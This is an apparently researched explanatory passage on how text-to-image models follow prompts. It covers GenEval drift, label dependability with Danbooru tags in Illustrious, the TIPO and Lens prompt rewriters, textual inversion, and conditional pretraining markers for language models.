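Comparing the two prompts helps diagnose the failure. If the lamp still appears when the prompt says "without a lamp" but disappears with a negative prompt, the model can draw the desk alone and has learned to link the word "lamp" to the object, so the problem is how it handles the word "without".

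### How GenEval drifted from human judgment

For years, developers measured prompt following with *GenEval* (2023), a set of 553 short prompts. The prompts test single objects, pairs of objects, colors, counts from two to four, simple positions, and pairs of objects with different colors. A detector finds the objects in each generated image, CLIP judges their colors, and a program compares their coordinates to check positions.

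SDXL, from 2023, did poorly on the harder parts of the benchmark. *DraCo* (2025) lists SDXL's scores as 0.39 for counting, 0.23 for giving two objects the right colors and 0.15 for position. SDXL's overall score was 0.55, while Lens scored 0.930 in 2026.

The automatic scores have become less trustworthy as the models improved. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures from eight models. These are some of the results, without any rewriting of the prompts:

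| Model | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval scores Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, but people rated Gemini slightly higher. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, where dining tables usually have chairs or people around them, so it can fail to recognize a table drawn differently. It also has trouble detecting a suitcase under a table because the two objects overlap. Kamath, Chang and colleagues call the growing mismatch between GenEval's scores and human ratings "benchmark drift".

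With rewritten prompts, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's pictures correct, so GenEval has little room left to show progress. *EPIC* (2026) reports that, of 227 pictures GenEval had marked wrong, GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) warns against treating a score below 0.95 as proof of a corresponding weakness in the model. A lead of two or three points on GenEval may now mean only that a model draws objects in ways the detector recognizes.

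### What current models can and cannot do

The best general-purpose models now largely avoid several once-famous failures. Gemini's 96.7% score means about 18 of 553 pictures were wrong. Even if all 18 came from one of the six categories, the model would still have been right about 80% of the time in that category. Leading models can therefore usually draw three cats, put a dog to the left of a chair, and give two objects different colors. Text in images has also become more readable. On a test of English passages of about 10 to 50 words, *Lens* lists a score of 0.981 out of 1 for Google's Nano Banana 2.

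Longer requests still fail often. *GenEval 2* has 800 prompts with three to ten requirements each, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". People judged the results:

| Model | Single requirements met | Whole prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-Image, with rewritten prompts | 85.3% | 35.8% |

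Much of the difference between the columns comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model meets each requirement 85% of the time, independently of the others, it fully satisfies 61% of prompts with three requirements and 20% of those with ten. The average over all the lengths in the test is 37%, close to Qwen-Image's 35.8%. So a model could score this low on whole prompts without any special difficulty with long sentences.

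Leading models had little trouble with objects and their attributes, but they were weaker on counts of up to seven, positions, and actions such as one animal chasing another. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly 60% of the time. Web captions seldom mention counts and positions, so the labels are a plausible cause, but the benchmark cannot confirm this because it tests finished models.

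Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, tested newer models on 801 prompts that they had chosen for being hard. One asks for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement:

| Model | All prompts | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 17.1% | 11.2% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
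| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5% | 40.8% | 26.7% |

These figures are weak evidence about everyday prompts, because the researchers left out the easy prompts. GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program that draws the picture. This lets it place exactly 35 objects, but its pictures looked less attractive than those of GPT-Image-2.5.

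The same study shows how to recognize a failure of reasoning. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the 23 dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The image model could evidently follow many of the instructions once a language model had done the calculations. On prompts about space and 3D, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. More explicit wording was not enough for these prompts, so the remaining fault probably lies in what the image model learned or how it draws.

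None of these benchmarks includes an anime model trained on tags, and Park and colleagues' evaluation does not show how often Illustrious puts the red shirt on the wrong person. The problem may therefore persist in a model whose training text never specified who was wearing what, even though Gemini has mostly overcome it.

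## Specifying intended behavior with learned labels

Someone who wants a picture of an army officer might type "1boy, general" into Illustrious. In the model's training text, "general" is the mildest rating a picture can have, so the likely result is a modestly dressed boy without a uniform. The word is correct English, and the failure follows from how the model learned it:

1. A word affects the picture only through what accompanied it in training. For the image network that means images, and for the text encoder it can also mean other text.
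2. The model learns whatever those images have in common, whether or not the people who wrote the word were thinking of it.
3. The user picks the word for what it means to the user.
4. The picture therefore matches the user's intention only as far as the two meanings overlap.

A label's learned and ordinary meanings often overlap well enough, as with "red hat". Illustrious's text encoders also learned from web captions, some of which presumably described military generals, so adding "military uniform" to a prompt containing "general" might produce an officer. But rephrasing a request in clearer English does not help if the clearer words were rare in the training text.

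### What makes a label dependable

A label gives dependable control if the people or programs that applied it met three conditions:

- They applied it consistently. If similar pictures have different labels, the model learns only a small difference between the labels, and swapping one for the other changes too little.
- They applied it whenever it was true. Otherwise, leaving the word out of a prompt does not keep the thing out of the picture.
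- They did not apply it mostly to pictures that share some unrelated trait. Otherwise, the word brings that trait along.

A label can meet one condition and fail another. The tag "scarf" is rarely wrong but is often missing from images that show a scarf, so it works better for adding a scarf than for keeping scarves out. Quality tags such as "masterpiece" can be applied to every image in a collection, but they change the style of generated images as well as the quality.

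### Rating tags as a control

Danbooru's rating tags are its most complete because uploaders have to rate every picture, while tags for details such as a scarf are optional. If a post isn't rated "explicit", somebody chose another rating for it.

Consistency is harder to judge, because there seems to be no published test of how often two volunteers would give the same picture the same rating. Ratings divide a continuous range into steps, as the hair-length tags do, so most disagreements are probably between neighboring ratings. If so, "general" and "explicit" should be easier for a model to tell apart than "general" and "sensitive". Danbooru's change from three ratings to four also means that similar drawings may have different ratings depending on when somebody last rated them.

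Ratings are also linked to other traits. AstraliteHeart found that explicit pictures tended to get higher scores. If Park and colleagues had ignored ratings when assigning quality tags, a user who typed "masterpiece" could have received more unrequested sexual pictures. The rating "general" probably has side effects too, because landscapes, animals and fully dressed characters are presumably more common under it. Adding the word may change the setting or the clothes, though a user who only wants to avoid nudity may not mind.

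Park and colleagues suggest typing "general" as a simple way to avoid unwanted content, but their evaluation did not test how well it works. They also released "guided" versions of Illustrious, which use another method in addition to the prompt word to control sexual content.

### Why Illustrious never drops explicit tags

Tag dropout makes a missing tag less informative, which helps with short prompts but causes problems with explicit content. If dropout removes the explicit tags from a picture's text, the model trains on an explicit picture with an innocent description.

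Suppose 20% of the training pictures are explicit and a single tag marks them. These invented figures show how many explicit pictures end up with text that doesn't mention it:

| Volunteers tag | The program keeps the tag | Explicit pictures among texts without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| all explicit pictures | 60% of the time | 9.1% |
| all explicit pictures | always | 0% |
| 95% of explicit pictures | always | 1.2% |

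In the first row, a prompt with no explicit words resembles training texts of which about one in eleven accompanied an explicit picture. When the program always keeps the tag for explicit content, the model learns that pictures without the tag are not explicit, so users can exclude such content by leaving the word out. The program can only keep tags that volunteers added, so it cannot correct for missing ones, as the last row shows.

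Park and colleagues report that the rule let users prevent the unrequested sexual pictures that ordinary dropout had caused, either by leaving the explicit tags out of the prompt or by using guidance to steer away from them. The reasoning is sound, but they give no counts and did not train the same model with and without the rule, so the size of the effect is unknown. A developer could measure it by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same pictures, protecting explicit tags in only one, and counting the explicit pictures among a few thousand that each copy makes from ordinary prompts.

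Park and colleagues take a similar approach to artists' names. They object to developers who hide the names of the artists whose work they train on, mainly because the artists then get no credit. Keeping the names also gives each style its own word, so a user can exclude it. They accept that the model's default look may be duller as a result.

A label like this helps people avoid explicit pictures, but it doesn't stop people from making them, since anyone can download Illustrious and type the tags. A developer who wants to prevent certain pictures altogether needs another safeguard.

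### Translating prompts into training text

Users rarely write the way a model's training text is written, so some developers put a second program in between. Yeh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TIPO*, describe a small language model that expands short prompts until they resemble training captions. They trained it on about 30 million text descriptions from Danbooru and two collections of model-captioned web images. For tags, the method is simple:

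1. Take a picture's full tag list and shuffle it.
2. Keep a random number of tags from the start of the list as a short prompt.
3. Train the model to continue the short prompt until it has written the whole list.

When a caption is made of sentences, the first is always kept because it usually contains the main information, and some of the others are dropped. When someone uses the program, it leaves their words in place and adds to them. They can read the additions and delete any they don't want.

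An early project report, also called *TIPO*, explains why this might help. A short prompt such as "scenery" fits an enormous range of pictures, and image models cover that range poorly. Generating pictures from many different detailed prompts should cover it better than reusing the short one.

Yeh and colleagues tested this with 32,768 tag prompts for scenery, using an anime model trained on Danbooru, and with 10,000 short sentences, using SDXL. Lower numbers are better for distance from real pictures and for flaws:

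| Prompt | Distance from real pictures | Attractiveness | Flaws | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery tags, original | 0.356 | 5.06 | 0.574 | 16.8 |
| Scenery tags, expanded | 0.228 | 6.26 | 0.081 | 13.3 |
| Short sentences, original | 0.096 | 5.84 | 0.289 | 38.2 |
| Short sentences, expanded | 0.117 | 5.85 | 0.287 | 37.1 |

Expansion helped a great deal with tags but hardly at all with sentences, where it made the pictures slightly less like real ones. The two tests used different image models, which may also explain some of the difference. Variety fell in both tests, but Yeh and colleagues caution that their measure of variety also rises with noise and visual defects, so part of the drop for tags may reflect fewer broken pictures. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model they used for comparison, made the scenery pictures slightly more attractive still but cut variety to 8.7, about half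 the original level.

In a separate comparison, people preferred pictures from expanded prompts to pictures from the original prompts in 80 of the 108 matchups with a clear winner. The vote measured overall preference, so a picture could win by being prettier even if it was further from what the prompt's writer had in mind.

Microsoft's *Lens* replaces the user's prompt instead of adding to it. A separate language model, which the developers call a reasoner, writes a new description. They improved its instructions by repeatedly giving GPT-5.5 the current version and a summary of the failures, and asking for a better one. The choice of language model made a large difference to Lens's score on GenEval, the test of objects, counts, colors and positions:

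| Rewriter | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.820 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.871 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.930 |

The smallest rewriter gave worse results than no rewriter. Qwen-Image, a rival model, scored 0.926 with GPT-5.5 as its rewriter, up from a listed 0.868 without it, so the rewriter accounts for most of Lens's apparent lead.

These scores also overstate what an ordinary user would gain. For GenEval, the developers wrote special instructions that explain how the test detects objects and judges colors. The rewriter receives the test's own list of required objects, counts, colors and positions, and must follow that list when it differs from the prompt. Part of the improvement therefore comes from writing prompts that suit the grader.

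Lens's rules for turning tags into sentences while keeping counts such as "2girls" are also specific to a test. They are part of its instructions for OneIG, a benchmark that includes anime prompts, and they forbid turning a drawing into a photograph. The general instructions do not mention tags, and all seven of their examples end in some kind of photography. A user who types a tag list into Lens may therefore not get the protection that the benchmark's prompts had.

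### What a rewriter adds

In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a girl in a cozy cafe with a cup of coffee. Their program adds 17 tags. Some, such as "sitting" and "indoors", only restate the request. Others give her long blonde hair, blue eyes, a smile and a bracelet, and have her look at the viewer. The program also adds a sentence that puts a staircase behind her.

Lens's general instructions tell the rewriter not to introduce "new important objects", but the examples show that it can still add many details. "A woman standing on a street" becomes a young woman with long dark hair and a beige trench coat. "A family portrait" becomes a father, a mother, a teenage daughter and a young son in a sunlit garden. The user didn't specify the woman's age or the family's members. A rewriter that learns from these examples could repeat such choices for many users. Yeh and colleagues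 acknowledge that automatic expansion can inherit biases from its training data.

The image model has to give the girl some hair color whether or not a rewriter specifies one. A rewriter at least puts the choice into words, where the user can change it. But a detail in the text applies to every picture made from it. Someone who makes 20 pictures from one expanded prompt will get 20 blonde girls, while the original prompt might have produced several hair colors. Expanding the prompt again for each picture avoids this, provided the rewriter doesn't add "blonde" every time.

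Rewriting can also hide an ambiguity. Lens's instructions rule out words such as "or" and "maybe", so a rewriter that receives the tags "1boy, 1girl, blue shirt, red shirt" has to assign a color to each person. The picture may match the rewritten prompt perfectly and still show the boy in a different shirt from the one the user intended. A test that compares the picture with the rewritten prompt would miss this mistake.

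### Asking for something that has no word

Sometimes no rewriting helps, because the training text has no word for what the user wants. The user can then show the model examples.

A reference image is the most direct way to specify a concept without naming it. Many programs accept a picture along with the prompt and convert it into numbers that the image network can use. But a picture of a particular hat also shows a head, a background and a drawing style, and the program cannot reliably determine which of these the user wants. For small changes, the user can instead mask part of a picture and have the model fill it in, leaving the rest unchanged. Park and colleagues report that Illustrious fills in masked areas without the mismatched colors of earlier models.

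An adapter can attach the concept to a new word if its maker puts that word in the captions of the training pictures. The conditions for a dependable label apply here too. If every picture shows the hat on the same girl, the new word will probably produce the girl as well as the hat. An adapter can also keep working on later versions of the model it was made for. Park and colleagues show one trained on version 0.1 of Illustrious that still worked on version 2.0, although the model had been trained further on millions of pictures.

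Textual inversion, which *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced, changes less than an adapter does. A text encoder begins by looking up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word in the prompt. Textual inversion leaves the text encoder and the image network exactly as they are and searches for a vector that stands for the new concept:

1. Invent a word, and give it the vector of an ordinary word for roughly the same thing, such as "cat" or "sculpture".
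2. Add noise to an example picture, and have the network predict the noise from a prompt that contains the invented word.
3. Adjust only the new vector so that the prediction improves.
4. Repeat, 5,000 times in the original experiments.

In the notation used for training, the result is

v* = the v that minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c(v))‖²

where c(v) is the encoded prompt with v in place of the invented word. This is the same error that the model learned from in the first place, but now only v can change. The finished vector is tiny. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) gives about 30 kilobytes for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with more than 5 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned model.

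Because the image network does not change, it was already able to produce anything the new vector elicits. When the method produces an object that no ordinary prompt could, it shows that the model can depict more than users can name. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh found the same with colored shapes, where adjusting the encoded prompt sometimes worked after written prompts had failed.

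The search for a vector can succeed even if the network had not learned the concept separately, because a vector can combine many features that the network learned elsewhere. Its numbers can be unlike those of any real word. The vector can also include accidental features, such as a table that appears in every example.

### Labeling the text that language models learn from

Language models can learn labels in much the same way, if a developer writes the labels into the training text. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues put "control codes" in front of documents to identify the kind of text that followed. A user could then begin a prompt with the code for the kind they wanted.

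Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels to mark text as good or bad. They did this for three separate goals: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. For each goal, they trained a small model with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words):

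1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code.
2. Score every piece with a program. For offensive language, this was an existing classifier that estimates how toxic a comment is.
3. Put a "good" marker before each piece that scores well enough and a "bad" marker before the rest.
4. Train the model to predict the marked text as usual.
5. To generate text, start with the "good" marker.

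An ordinary model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 with the markers. The marked model was also more robust when the researchers searched for prompts that would provoke offensive replies. Marking each sentence worked substantially better than marking whole documents, presumably because a mostly polite document can contain an insult.

Korbak and colleagues compared the markers with four alternatives, including discarding low-scoring documents. Discarding documents beat the markers on code style, but no alternative beat them on either of the other two goals, and no other alternative beat them on code style. Across all three goals, the markers gave the best balance between avoiding bad text and staying close to the output of GPT-3, a much larger model. The markers let the model learn from bad material without imitating it by default, as quality tags do with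 rough sketches.

The markers meet two of the conditions for a dependable label unusually well, because a program applies them to nearly every sentence and uses the same rule each time. However, they can also track unrelated traits. If a toxicity classifier gives text a higher score whenever it mentions a minority group, the "good" marker will partly mean "does not mention that group". Korbak and colleagues used a version of the classifier trained on data designed to reduce such bias. They tested the results with the same classifier, so the experiment cannot reveal polite threats or other harm that the classifier misses.

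Markers for a text's source or general quality could have similar side effects. A model that learned a marker for encyclopedia articles would associate it with their tone and usual subjects as well as their accuracy, so someone who used the marker to get accurate answers might also get a dry tone.

Most of Illustrious's training text presumably has no explicit tags, so their absence is normal and informative. Korbak and colleagues' models, by contrast, saw a "good" or "bad" marker before almost everything, so unmarked text is unfamiliar to them. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis version of the work, suggests this is why the models trained with markers seemed to lose some general ability when measured on ordinary text. Leaving the markers off more of the training text would make ordinary text more familiar, but it would also leave more bad text unmarked.

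Language models pose another complication because the label and the output are both text. A model that has learned to write markers along with sentences could produce a "bad" marker halfway through an answer and carry on in that style. For the tests on offensive language and personal information, the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both markers to zero during generation. For code, they blocked only the "bad" marker and let the model write "good" before each new line. A developer can enforce such a block when the model runs on a company's own servers, but users who download the model can remove it.

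### Where the comparison with tags breaks down

Korbak and colleagues' models only continued text. Developers of chat models then train them on examples of instructions and suitable replies, and reward replies that people or other models rate highly. An instruction such as "do not mention the price" therefore works partly because of what accompanied those words in ordinary text and partly because training rewarded the model for following similar instructions.

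Users can also correct a mismatch in meaning by telling a chat model how they are using a word. For example, someone can say that "general" will refer to an army officer, and the model can use that definition for the rest of the conversation. Typing the same explanation into Illustrious would only add more words to the prompt, each with its own learned associations.

Later training does not necessarily erase what a model learned before. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that large language models tend to retain their training data, more so as they get larger. When they added the markers only toward the end of training, for either 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens, the models produced more offensive text than the one trained with markers from the start. These models were all less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, so the experiment is weak evidence about how far later training can reshape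 a current chat model.

Some image models now receive similar training, so the contrast is partly between older and newer systems. After training Lens on captions, its developers trained it further on 8,406 prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote up to ten checks for each prompt, such as whether a playground has exactly five empty swings. GPT-4.1-mini then judged Lens's pictures against the checks, and training favored the pictures that passed. The word "five" now affects Lens's pictures partly because GPT-4.1-mini counted the swings, even if captions seldom gave exact numbers. Any counting errors GPT-4.1-mini makes also affect what Lens learns.

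This training helps most with the kinds of request it covers. Lens's average accuracy on a test of written text in images was 0.869 when the developers included prompts asking for such text, and 0.832 when they left them out. Their instructions for writing the prompts also exclude anime, cartoons and all other non-photographic styles. Lens may therefore have become better at showing the right number of swings in a photographic image without getting better at following a tag such as "two side up".
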